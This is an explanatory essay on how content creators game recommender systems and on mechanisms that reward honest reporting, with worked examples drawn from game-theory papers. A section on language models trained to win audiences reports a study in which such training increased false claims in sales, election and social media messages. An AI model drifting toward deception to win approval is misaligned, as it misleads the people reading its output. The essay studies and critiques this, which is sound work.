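Creators can gain an entire audience by exaggerating how relevant their content is, whereas one rater among thousands gains little by exaggerating because she can hardly move an average. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) points out that creators' income on YouTube, for example, rises in proportion to their views. Creators also know more about a new video than the platform does, because nobody has watched it yet. They can change a title or a tag in seconds, while making a better video can take weeks.

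Suppose creators A and B each made a video about bicycle repair, and the platform has one slot to fill. A's video has a true relevance of 0.9 to the user, and B's has 0.6. The platform can't measure relevance, so it asks the creators to report it on a scale from 0 to 1. It shows the video with the higher report and breaks ties at random.

| A reports | B reports | Who gets the slot | Average relevance to the user |
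|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | A | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | B | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | A | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | A or B, 50% each | 0.75 |

If A is honest, B can take the slot by claiming 1.0. A then has to claim 1.0 as well, even though A's video deserves the slot. The only Nash equilibrium is for both creators to claim 1.0, which leaves the user 0.15 worse off on average. The platform can't learn anything from these reports, so it can do no better than picking at random.

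More competitors make this worse. If eight creators with barely related videos, each worth 0.2 to the user, also claim 1.0, the average value of all the videos with that claim falls to 0.31.

### What limits the lie

Most creators don't claim that every video suits everyone, because viewers who feel misled leave early, press "dislike" or stop trusting the channel, and the platform may penalise creators it catches exaggerating.

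Suppose the slot is worth $100 to B. When A claims 1.0, lying raises B's chance of getting the slot from zero to 50%, so the lie is worth $50. If the platform catches one false claim in ten, B will still lie unless getting caught costs more than $500. A creator who can simply open a new account may have far less than that to lose.

Reputation can be a weak incentive even for creators who stay for years. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) models creators who publish repeatedly on a platform that learns from each item how often to recommend its creator. With their usual settings, two standard learning algorithms give new observations less influence over time, so the 10,000th item might count for about a hundredth as much as the first. The creators also value future rewards less than immediate ones. Making a good item takes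 effort now and brings only a few more recommendations later, so their effort falls towards zero in the long run. The paper is about effort rather than honesty, but the same reasoning applies to a misleading title if the disappointment it causes barely affects the creator's later recommendations.

### False labels, inflated signals and changed content

Suppose a creator has filmed an apple pie baking in an ordinary oven, and viewers are currently looking for air fryer recipes. There are three ways to reach them:

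- **A false label.** The creator tags the video "air fryer".
- **An inflated signal.** The creator buys 1,000 likes, or adds a shocking thumbnail that has little to do with the pie.
- **Changed content.** The creator buys an air fryer and films a new recipe.

False labels and inflated signals are misreporting, because they make the video seem more relevant than it is. Filming a new recipe actually makes the video more relevant, which benefits viewers who own air fryers. In *Performative Recommendation*, Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023) model how an item's true relevance can change when its creator alters it to get a higher score. In simulations based on Yelp restaurants, they found that a system that anticipates these changes can encourage creators to make more varied content.

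Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for web search in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*. They separate "white-hat" changes, which don't make a document worse, from "black-hat" ones such as spam. But white-hat changes can have unwelcome effects too. Reinman and colleagues cite evidence that publishers imitate documents that ranked highly in the past, which leaves users with similar results.

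Some cases, such as keyword stuffing, are hard to classify. Repeating "air fryer" fifty times on a recipe page changes its content, but the extra words are there only to raise its ranking. In the model used in *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025), a page's score can start to fall once the page concentrates too heavily on one query, which removes the reason to keep adding keywords.

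### A model of clickbait and quality

A creator can also make a good video and give it a misleading title. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study creators who choose how much to invest in quality (q) and how much to use gaming tricks (g), such as clickbait or deliberately offensive language. In the simplest version of the model,

User's benefit = q − g/t + α

Engagement = q + g

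Creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and α (alpha) is what she gets from content made with no effort, compared with doing something else. The cost of a unit of gaming, γ (gamma), is at least 0 and less than 1, so raising engagement through gaming always costs less than raising it through quality. Having an item shown to the user is worth 1 to its creator. Among the items that would leave her no worse off than doing something else, the platform shows her the one with the highest engagement.

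Gaming takes little effort, so a creator adds as much as the user will tolerate before putting any effort into quality. Suppose t and α are both 1. With no quality, a creator can use up to 1 unit of gaming before the user's benefit falls below zero. With 0.5 units of quality, the limit rises to 1.5. Quality and clickbait therefore rise together, because users will tolerate a more irritating title on a better video.

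In equilibrium, creators choose their level of effort at random, since a rival could narrowly beat any predictable choice. Suppose there are two creators and gaming takes no effort. Each picks a quality level between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. A creator who picks 0.7 has a 70% chance of winning and puts in effort worth 70% of a win, so the expected net gain is zero, as it is at every other level. The user sees the better of the two items, whose quality q averages 2/3. But its creator has also added q + 1 units of gaming, so the user's benefit is q − (q + 1) + 1 = 0.

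The table gives the results of solving this example for different costs of gaming and different ways of ranking.

| How the platform ranks | Average quality shown | User's average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, gaming is free (γ = 0) | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Random recommendation beats ranking by engagement because it gives creators no reason to compete. They put in no effort and use no tricks, and the user gets the basic benefit of 1. Ranking by quality would be far better than either, but a platform usually can't observe quality directly.

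Immorlica and colleagues prove that average quality falls when gaming requires more effort, because creators have less effort left for quality. They suggest that publishing the ranking formula might therefore raise quality, since creators wouldn't have to work out how to game it. But users in this example are slightly better off when gaming is harder, because they see less clickbait, even though quality is lower. Higher average quality is therefore a weak argument for making gaming easier.

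The result about random recommendation also has limits. It requires effortless content to be better than doing something else (α above zero). Otherwise, both methods give the user zero benefit. It also assumes that all users have the same tolerance for gaming. When Immorlica and colleagues allowed for two kinds of user in a related version of the model, they found that engagement ranking did better than random recommendation in some cases and worse in others.

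A more basic problem is that users in the model can see how much gaming an item contains before they consume it, whereas clickbait usually works because real users can't. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that, for clickbait, we can interpret a negative benefit as the point at which someone quits the platform, but a person may put up with many bad articles before quitting.

They also looked for the predicted link between quality and gaming in survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users, collected in the same project as the 2023 Twitter audit. They measured a tweet's quality by its number of likes, and gaming by how angry its author seemed. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. For non-political tweets, it was 0.05 in the engagement-based feed and almost zero in the chronological one. This only weakly supports the model, because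 people may like an angry tweet for its anger rather than its quality.

### When creators change what they make

Other models leave out deception and predict what creators will make when the platform understands their content perfectly. In one, which Hron and colleagues call an exposure game, each creator chooses what kind of item to make, and each item gets a score for how well it matches the user's tastes. The chance that a user sees an item follows the formula used earlier for a viewer choosing between films, except that each score is first divided by τ (tau). Raising τ increases exploration, meaning the platform more often shows items other than the best match. If A's video scores 0.9 and B's scores 0.6, the user sees A's video 95% of the time when τ is 0.1, but only 57% of the time when τ is 1.

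Hron and colleagues prove that high exploration encourages broadly appealing content and low exploration encourages specialisation, although one might expect more exploration to help niche creators. When τ is high, a small improvement in the score adds about the same amount of exposure with every user, so creators do best by pleasing the average user. When τ is low, almost all the exposure goes to the best match, so a creator does better by coming first with one group than second with everyone.

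An exposure game may have no equilibrium in which each creator settles on a single item. In that case, at least one creator can always gain by switching to a different item, so creators may keep changing topics in response to each other.

Ordinary experiments would be a poor way to detect these effects, because creators take time to adapt and a platform can't assign them to separate versions of itself as easily as it can show a new algorithm to half its users. Hron and colleagues therefore propose simulating creators' responses before launching an algorithm, which they demonstrated with film and music data.

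Creators in an exposure game choose only what kind of content to make. In the model by Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, they also choose its quality, and better content costs more. Suppose half of users care only about cooking and half only about chess. A video worth a to one group costs its creator a^β, where β (beta) determines how steeply costs rise with quality. Making a video worth a to both groups multiplies the cost by 2^(β/2):

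| β | Cost of pleasing both groups, compared with one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 2 times |
| 4 | 4 times |

Pleasing both groups doubles the audience, so it is worthwhile when β is below 2 but not when β is above 2. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that in this case all creators can settle on the same mixed genre only if β is at most 2. Above 2, they specialise. Specialists can make a profit because they face less competition within their genre, whereas competition reduces profits to zero when everyone makes the same kind of content.

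These creators respond to the algorithm as deliberately as B did in falsely claiming 1.0. But because the platform can't be fooled, they can get more exposure only by making something that more users want, or that one group wants more.

### How much weight should a signal get?

A real platform has to infer relevance from signals such as clicks, likes and shares, and creators can influence some of these more easily than others. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, consider three properties of a signal:

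- **Value-faithfulness** is how much more likely a user is to take the action on a better item than on a worse one.
- **Noise** is how uncertain the platform's prediction of the action is, measured by its variance.
- **Strategy-robustness** is how hard it is for creators to manipulate the action.

They prove that the best weights for users are proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance. Suppose Facebook's "love" reaction is more faithful than an ordinary like, but rarer and so harder to predict:

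| Signal | Value-faithfulness | Variance | Ratio | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 | 29% |
| Like | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 71% |

The like gets more weight even though it says less about what users value, because the platform can predict it more reliably.

In the model, two creators compete for one user's attention, and each puts more effort into manipulating a signal if it has a high weight or is easy to manipulate. Manipulation is equally hard for both, so they make the same effort, and the better item comes first as often as it would if neither had tried. Users lose nothing, however easy the signals are to game, but the creators waste their effort. A platform that cares about creators should therefore give more weight to signals that are hard to game.

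This result holds only if exaggeration raises both scores equally. In the bicycle video example, the scale stopped at 1.0, so the difference between A and B disappeared. If each creator had added 0.3, A would have led by 1.2 to 0.9 and the user would have got the better video. The manipulation also wouldn't cancel out if B could buy likes more cheaply than A. How easy the system is to game probably matters more to users in practice than in the model.

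When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of a like. Milli, Pierson and Garg cite internal evidence that the heavy weight on angry reactions led to more false, toxic and low-quality posts on the platform.

The three researchers tested their formula on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They calculated weights from one month's data in 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links. Their weights produced more value for users than Facebook's, with less misinformation and better-quality sites. But the researchers defined value by how closely each reaction correlated with "love", and creators had no chance to respond to the new weights. The test therefore supports the advice about noise, but not the advice about gaming.

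### What creators do in practice

Website owners could list a page's subjects in a hidden "keywords" tag, one of the earliest signals of what a web page was about. So many owners filled it with popular but irrelevant terms that the tag became useless as a signal, and Google confirmed in 2009 that it ignored the tag when ranking pages.

Headlines are harder to ignore because readers use them too. The website Upworthy used to test several headlines for the same story on random groups of readers. Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these versions in 2023 and found that each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%. Since the story stayed the same, the extra clicks came from the wording. A publisher can therefore attract more readers without improving the article, though the study doesn't show that the negative headlines were misleading.

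Fake engagement is cheap to buy. In 2019, researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence spent €300 on 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers across Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of it was still online. Prices and detection methods have probably changed since then.

Restaurant reviews give some idea of which businesses cheat. Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas reported in 2016 that Yelp's software had filtered out about 16% of reviews of restaurants in the Boston area as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious favourable reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which depend less on Yelp for their reputation, had fewer suspicious favourable reviews. This fits the idea that businesses cheat when they have more to gain and less to lose. The 16%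 figure is only an estimate of the share of reviews that were fake, since the filter could remove honest reviews and miss fake ones.

Creators also change their content, sometimes for the worse. After Facebook changed its weights in 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, warned that the new system was promoting divisive material. According to leaked Facebook documents, European political parties complained that the change had forced them to be more negative, which had pushed them towards more extreme policies. The parties weren't necessarily misreporting anything, and they may have had other reasons for being negative. But if their account is right, the weights changed what they said as well as how many people saw it.

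### Writing for AI-generated answers

Search engines and chat assistants increasingly answer questions directly and cite a few web pages as sources, but few people follow the links. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) cites an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked on one of its sources, while 15% clicked on an ordinary result when there was no summary. Because fewer people click through to websites, publishers have a strong reason to compete for citations. Changing a page to make AI systems more likely to cite it is called generative engine optimization.

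Much of the usual advice about how to get AI systems to cite a page may be wrong. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected 158,099 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity over 90 days. The answers were to commercial questions, mostly about home internet services in the United States. Pages with the features that consultants recommend got more citations, but the advantage disappeared when they compared pages from the same website.

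| Feature of the page | Difference in citations across websites | Difference within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| List of frequently asked questions | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Labels that help software read the page | +7.5% | −5.3% |

None of the differences within websites was statistically significant. Popular websites use these features more often, and they get more citations for other reasons.

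Matching the questions people ask did help. Within a website, pages whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to a question had 15.5% more citations, and pages with closer titles had 14.1% more. A publisher could do this honestly by answering a common question, or dishonestly by using the title to promise an answer the page doesn't contain. Chen and Koudas measured the text's similarity to the questions but not its accuracy, so their results can't show which of these publishers were doing.

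Publishers have only limited control over whether AI search tools cite their pages. Chen and Koudas found that, for ChatGPT, page features explained just 2.8% of the variation in citations within a website, while the pages its search retrieved explained 32%. ChatGPT rewrites a user's question into new searches each time, and publishers can't see them. Chen and Koudas used small models through the companies' programming interfaces, so the exact percentages may not apply to the versions most people use. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) also found so much randomness in which sources appear that optimising for a high position may be unreliable.

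Publishers can still be tempted to cheat when they are unsure what works. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) proposes a way to rewrite pages so that AI systems cite them more, and warns that people could misuse such techniques by inventing citations or adding unsupported claims. Its instructions to the rewriting model forbid this, but other publishers can leave that rule out.

Competition for citations may also never stabilize. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who move their pages closer to an AI system's answer to get cited, even though this takes them away from what they originally wanted to say. The system builds its answer partly from those same pages, so the answer changes as publishers edit them. If the system cites only the closest page, there may be no equilibrium. In simulations, sharing citations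 more smoothly usually led to a stable outcome, but stability didn't always make users or publishers better off.

### Language models trained to win audiences

Creators can also use language models to write their titles, posts and product descriptions, and train those models on what audiences prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such training leads to more deception. They trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model played an audience of 20 different people, who compared pairs of messages, explained their thoughts and chose the one they preferred. The trained models learned from the choices and the explanations. Another model then checked the trained models' messages for false claims.

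| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Nobody rewarded the models for lying, but they learned from winning messages, and some of those presumably won because they exaggerated.

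The paper's summary makes the effect sound larger than it is. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, which the summary reports as a 188.6% rise. The summary also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The "sales" are wins in comparisons judged by a simulated audience, not purchases.

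Llama's social media posts are an exception. After training, they won more often but contained fewer false claims, so winning an audience doesn't always require more deception. The experiment doesn't show why Llama differed from Qwen on this task.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained version of Llama and one by the original. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), people said the trained model's description would make them more likely to buy the product. That is close to the model's success rate with the simulated audience. The people had not used the products, so they had little chance of spotting a false claim.

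## Can a platform make honest reporting pay for creators?

Someone reading a product description usually can't check its claims, but a platform that recommends the product to thousands of people can compare those claims with how buyers reacted. If sellers lose more exposure later by exaggerating than they gain now, they do better by describing their products honestly.

But creators also choose what to make, so a platform can reward the wrong content even when nobody is able to lie.

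### Why showing the best match can backfire

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) studies a platform that already knows how satisfied each user would be with each item. Creators choose which item to offer and want the platform to show it as often as possible. The obvious rule is to show each user the item that suits them best.

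In one of their examples, the first creator can offer item 1 or item 2, and the second creator has only item 3.

| Satisfaction | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Item 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Item 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Users would be better off if the first creator offered item 2, because their total satisfaction would be 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6. But item 2 beats item 3 only with user 3, while item 1 narrowly beats item 3 with users 2 and 3. The creator therefore offers item 1, and total satisfaction falls to 2.0.

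These two creators reach a stable outcome, but that isn't always possible. In another example, two creators can each offer any of three items, which beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Whatever they choose, one of them would do better by switching.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that a fair rule that always shows something cannot guarantee a stable outcome. They call a rule fair if it never shows a user a worthless item, treats equally satisfying items equally, and shows the most satisfying item more often than the others. Fairness also requires that a user's chance of seeing an item not depend on who the other users are.

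Their solution is to show nothing some of the time. They call it the Shapley mediator, after the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out a way to divide a group's earnings according to what each member adds. For each user, the platform does the following:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is higher than the user's satisfaction with every item, it shows nothing.
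3. Otherwise, it picks at random among the items whose satisfaction level is at least as high as the number.

The two bicycle repair videos from earlier have relevance 0.9 and 0.6. The number is below 0.6 in 60% of cases, when both videos qualify and each is equally likely to be shown. It falls between 0.6 and 0.9 in another 30%, when only the better video qualifies. The user therefore sees the better video 60% of the time, the other 30%, and neither 10%.

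Under this rule, narrowly beating a rival matters less than satisfying users. In the first example, the creator now gets an average of 1.6 showings from item 2 and 0.7 from item 1, so she offers item 2. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that creators who keep switching to more profitable items will always eventually stop switching.

Total satisfaction in the example is 2.145, if seeing nothing is worth zero. This is better than 2.0 but well short of 2.6, because users sometimes see nothing or the worse item. The proportional loss has no upper limit. For example, if the only item available is worth 0.1 to a user, the platform shows it one time in ten, and its average value to her falls to 0.01. The loss is also unlimited when the platform shows the best match and creators respond to that rule, so neither rule protects users. *From Recommendation Systems to Facility Location Games* (2018), a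 later paper from the same group, notes that the requirements behind the Shapley mediator don't include users' welfare.

The rule is better suited to adverts in an app, where users are happiest seeing none. In that case, users always get at least a quarter of the best possible total, and numerical calculations suggest they get at least 57%.

The Shapley mediator wouldn't make creators honest. If the platform had to rely on their claims, both makers of bicycle videos would still claim 1.0, and each video would appear half the time.

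### Checking claims against results

Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, designed a way to check creators' claims. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, involves choosing repeatedly between options and learning about each one only by trying it. Here the options are K creators, and the platform chooses one of them for each of T users:

1. The platform announces the rule it will use to choose.
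2. A user arrives, and each creator privately learns the true features of her item for that user.
3. Each creator reports these features to the platform, truthfully or not.
4. The platform shows one creator's item and observes a reward, which depends on the item's true features and some luck.

The expected reward is a weighted sum of the true features, with weights that represent users' tastes. Suppose clarity has a weight of 0.8 and humour a weight of 0.2. A video that scores 0.5 on both has an expected reward of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If its creator reports 0.8 for clarity, the expected reward appears to be 0.74, but the average reward is still 0.5.

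Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that ordinary algorithms fail in this setting. The only Nash equilibrium is for every creator to report the best possible features every time, so the platform chooses at random. In the bicycle example, each user loses 0.15 on average, so regret is 1,500 after 10,000 users and 15,000 after 100,000.

This happens even if the platform knows users' tastes perfectly. It also happens with LinUCB, a standard algorithm that learns tastes as it goes, and with an algorithm built to withstand tampered data. The rewards are evidence that creators are exaggerating, but these algorithms don't penalise a creator whose past claims were false.

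The proposed remedy borrows from the "grim trigger" strategy in game theory, in which a player cooperates until the other player cheats and then never cooperates again. When the platform knows users' tastes, it shows the item with the highest claimed value and keeps a running total for each creator. It permanently drops a creator if

sum of her claims > sum of observed rewards + 2√(n log T)

where n is the number of times it has shown her items and log is the natural logarithm. The last term protects honest creators who have been unlucky.

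Suppose T is 10,000, so log T is 9.21, and a creator overstates the value of every item by 0.3. Ignoring luck, the platform drops her when

0.3n > 2√(9.21n)

which first happens at the 410th showing. The same calculation gives these results for other lies:

| Overstatement per showing | When the platform drops her | Total overstatement by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 103rd showing | 62 |
| 0.3 | 410th showing | 123 |
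| 0.1 | 3,685th showing | 369 |
| 0.05 | Not within 10,000 showings | 500 |

Small lies are hard to distinguish from bad luck, so a creator who tells them can exaggerate more in total. Luck can also delay detection. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the total overstatement after n showings will almost certainly stay below 4√(n log T). A creator who overstates by 0.3 each time could therefore last about 1,640 showings before being caught.

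### How strong are the guarantees?

This rule has at most a 1/T² chance of dropping an honest creator by mistake, or one in 100 million when T is 10,000. If everyone else is honest, the number of extra showings a creator can gain by lying grows roughly with √T, so those showings become a smaller share of the total as the number of users rises. Honesty is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium.

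Kleine Buening and colleagues suspect that exact honesty is incompatible with low regret when rewards are noisy, because nobody could detect a single false claim. They can achieve both when there is no noise and users' tastes are known. The platform drops a creator after one false claim, and for the last K + 1 users, where K is the initial number of creators, it picks at random among those who remain. With two creators, an honest one can expect at least 1.5 showings in the last three rounds. A lie would gain her at most one extra showing before the platform dropped her, so she does better by being honest.

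If all creators are honest, the grim trigger rule costs users almost nothing. Creators might settle on a different equilibrium, however, in which they exploit the allowance for bad luck. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium regret grows no faster than

K²√(KT log T)

This bound grows only a little over tenfold when the number of users grows 100-fold, so the average loss per user falls. But it rises steeply with the number of creators. With five creators and 10,000 users, the bound is about 17,000, leaving aside a constant factor, while the largest possible loss is 10,000. The guarantee is therefore of little use at that scale, and with 100 creators the platform would need about 260 billion users before the bound fell below the largest possible loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues believe that the K² factor is an artefact of their proof. Without it, the figure for five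 creators would be about 680.

If a platform doesn't know users' tastes, false reports also distort what it learns about them. The second version of the mechanism therefore estimates separately for each creator how her reports relate to rewards. If a cook describes every recipe as "quick", including those that take two hours, the platform learns what reward to expect from recipes she calls "quick". The platform may never learn users' true tastes, but the mechanism doesn't require it to.

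This version drops a creator when a low estimate of what users should have got, based on her reports, is still higher than a high estimate of what they did get. For each past showing, the platform uses the estimate it had at the time. Its latest estimate would be useless here because the platform has already adjusted it to fit her actual rewards.

If creators are honest, regret is roughly proportional to d√(KT), where d is the number of features. The regret bound that holds in every equilibrium is again larger by a factor of K².

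Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the second version in a simulation with five creators and five features. The simulation ran for 20 epochs of 10,000 rounds, and after each epoch the creators adjusted their reports to get more showings. LinUCB did better than the new mechanism at first, while everyone was honest, because it could pool data from all the creators. By the last epoch, LinUCB did little better than choosing at random, while the new mechanism did about as well as at the start. Creators still misreported their features under the new mechanism, but this hardly changed what the platform showed.

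The guarantees assume that creators never make an item look worse than it is. This assumption matters because understating some items can hide overstatements of others. Suppose a creator's videos alternate between worthless (0) and excellent (1), and she claims 0.5 for all of them. Her rival's videos are always worth 0.25. Her claims match her average reward, so the platform never drops her and shows her videos every time. Users get 0.5 on average, but they would get 0.625 if the platform replaced her worthless videos with her rival's.

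### An earlier mechanism against clickbait

The same researchers, Kleine Buening and colleagues, published a mechanism in 2023 to discourage clickbait. In their model, each creator chooses how often users click on her item, for instance by writing a more or less tempting headline, and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The value users get after clicking is fixed.

Creators in the clickbait model influence users directly, while those in the later model give false information only to the platform. In the later model, an item can also be worth more to some users than to others, so the platform has to find the best creator for each user. In both models, the platform needs to know how much users gained, not just whether they clicked.

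### Promising creators an audience

Even an honest creator may not know what users want. In *Content Prompting*, Prasad, Mladenov and Boutilier (2023) propose that platforms suggest new content to creators and promise them a minimum audience for trying it.

Suppose a creator makes snorkelling videos, which bring her a payoff of 6. She believes she would be only moderately good at scuba videos, with a skill of 0.5, and that they would attract an audience of 8. She expects a payoff of 0.5 × 8 = 4, so she never tries them, even if they would actually bring her a payoff of 9.

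The platform can change her mind by promising an audience of just over 12, which would make scuba diving worth more than 6 to her. That is enough only if she trusts the platform completely. If she gives equal weight to its promise and her own estimate, it has to promise more than 16. The platform can build trust first by making smaller promises and keeping them.

In simulations with 5 creators and 50 users, prompting raised users' average benefit by 5.8% when there were 10 possible kinds of content and by 10.7% when there were 20. The gain was only about 3.5% with tastes estimated from real film ratings. With 50 kinds of content, the method for prompting many creators at once still hadn't found any workable plan after 12 hours.

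In these simulations, the platform knows creators' skills and users' tastes, and creators don't try to outwit it. Real creators would have reason to bargain. The snorkeller might say she needs an audience of 16 when she would switch for 12.

Boutilier and colleagues discuss a similar problem with creators who will stop publishing unless they get a certain number of viewers. If the platform asks creators for this number, they have an incentive to overstate it, but not by too much. Suppose the platform has 1,000 viewers to share among three creators who each need 300. One of them could claim to need 400 and get them, but if she claims 500, the platform can't satisfy everyone and may leave her out. She doesn't know exactly how many viewers the others need, so a large exaggeration is risky.

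Prompts can also lead to a standoff. Suppose two cooks share an audience of 100 viewers, and the platform suggests that one of them switch to baking. Switching would be worth as much to her as 60 viewers, after accounting for the effort of learning to bake. Both cooks would gain if either one switched, but each would rather keep all 100 viewers while the other learns to bake. The cook who is asked may therefore refuse, hoping the platform will ask the other.

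### When viewers have private information too

*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that doesn't know how able its creators are or how much its viewers value quality. The platform asks both groups and designs its recommendations so that neither gains by lying.

Creators who report a high ability get a larger audience, but only if they deliver content of a correspondingly high quality. Otherwise they get no audience at all. Suppose quality equals ability times effort, and the platform offers two deals:

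| Creator's gain after effort | Quality 1 for an audience worth 1.2 | Quality 4 for an audience worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Ability 2 | 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The less able creator could claim an ability of 2, but she would have to work so hard to keep up the pretence that she would be worse off. The more able creator would also be worse off if she pretended to be less able, because the audience would be too small.

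The platform can put content and adverts into a single ordered feed and let viewers decide when to stop scrolling. Those who care more about quality will scroll further and see more of both, so the platform can learn how much viewers care from where they stop, without asking them to fill in a form.

The platform encourages honest reporting in order to maximise advertising revenue. To motivate creators, it shows some viewers content that isn't worth their time. It might show a sports fan an excellent cooking video she doesn't want, because the extra audience encourages the cook to make better videos for people who do want them. Creators below a certain level of ability get no audience. Private information makes the platform even more selective and can eliminate niche subjects altogether.

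### New accounts, collusion and honest newcomers

The grim trigger works only if dropping a creator has lasting consequences. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume a fixed set of creators, but on many platforms someone can return under a new name. A creator who overstates by 0.3 could use an account for 410 showings, abandon it and open another, so 10,000 showings would take about 25 accounts. The version for unknown tastes might even help her, because it drops creators less readily when it has little data on them. A platform could prevent this by verifying identities or requiring a deposit, but both would also deter some honest people.

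Chen and colleagues' mechanism is less vulnerable to creators opening new accounts, because a creator gets her audience only after delivering the promised quality. But the platform has to show new content to some viewers to find out how good it is, so a creator with many accounts could still collect these trial showings.

Keeping a separate estimate for each creator gives some protection against collusion, because a group can't distort the platform's estimate of another creator's work or get her dropped by lying about the group's own work. But the guarantees cover only one creator changing her strategy at a time. Ten accounts run by the same person would each get their own allowance for bad luck, and together they could exaggerate about three times as much as one account with the same total number of showings. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite research on creators who submit copies of the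 same item, but their mechanism doesn't address such copies.

The rule is also harsh on honest newcomers who misjudge their own work. In the model, creators know exactly how relevant their items are. A real beginner may overestimate her videos' relevance by 0.3, and the platform would drop her as quickly as it would drop a liar. A temporary suspension would be less severe, but the proofs depend on permanent removal. Newcomers would do better under the Shapley mediator, which gives some exposure to any item that a user would find at all satisfying.

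### Honest claims about the wrong thing

All these mechanisms depend on measuring what users gain. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz take users' satisfaction as known, and Prasad and colleagues assume that a creator's reward equals the user's benefit. Boutilier and colleagues point out that, in practice, platforms rarely try to assess true utility and instead rely on substitutes such as return visits.

A mechanism that rewards honesty can still promote the wrong content if the platform uses a poor substitute for reader satisfaction. Of the two headlines discussed earlier, B got twice as many clicks, but A satisfied more readers. If the platform counts a click as a reward of 1, honest publishers will claim 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. Neither claim will set off the grim trigger, and the platform will show B to everyone.

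If the reward is instead 1 for each satisfied reader, A is worth 0.08 and B only 0.06, so the platform should show A. A publisher who kept claiming 0.20 for B would overstate its value by 0.14, and the platform would drop B after about 1,880 showings. The same rule applies in both cases, but it protects readers only when the reward is based on their satisfaction.

A platform that measures reward badly can even punish creators for telling the truth. Suppose a documentary is worth 0.7 to viewers on reflection, but the platform measures reward by watch time and records only 0.4. If its creator honestly claims 0.7, the platform will drop her at about the 410th showing. She can stay by claiming 0.4, but then she will lose to a prank video with a recorded reward of 0.65 that viewers watch compulsively and later regret.

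Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume that creators can change what they report but not the reward. That assumption is reasonable for a hidden tag that only the platform reads, but it fails for a shocking thumbnail, which attracts clicks, and for bought likes, which make a false claim look accurate.

A platform could base creators' rewards on survey answers, since random errors in the answers would mostly cancel out. But if only one showing in 1,000 produces an answer, it would take about 410,000 showings to detect an overstatement of 0.3, and many creators will never get that many.

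### Are any of these mechanisms in use?

None of these papers reports using its mechanism on a real platform. Prasad and colleagues say practical use would require large-scale experiments and better evidence about how creators behave. In 2023, Boutilier and colleagues wrote that mechanism design had played "at best a minor role" in recommender systems.

Online advertising can be seen as a success for mechanism design, because platforms routinely use auctions to decide which adverts to show. Advertisers pay for their place, so they can lose money by overstating what it is worth to them. Many recommender systems can't charge creators in this way, so exposure is the main reward they can offer for honesty.
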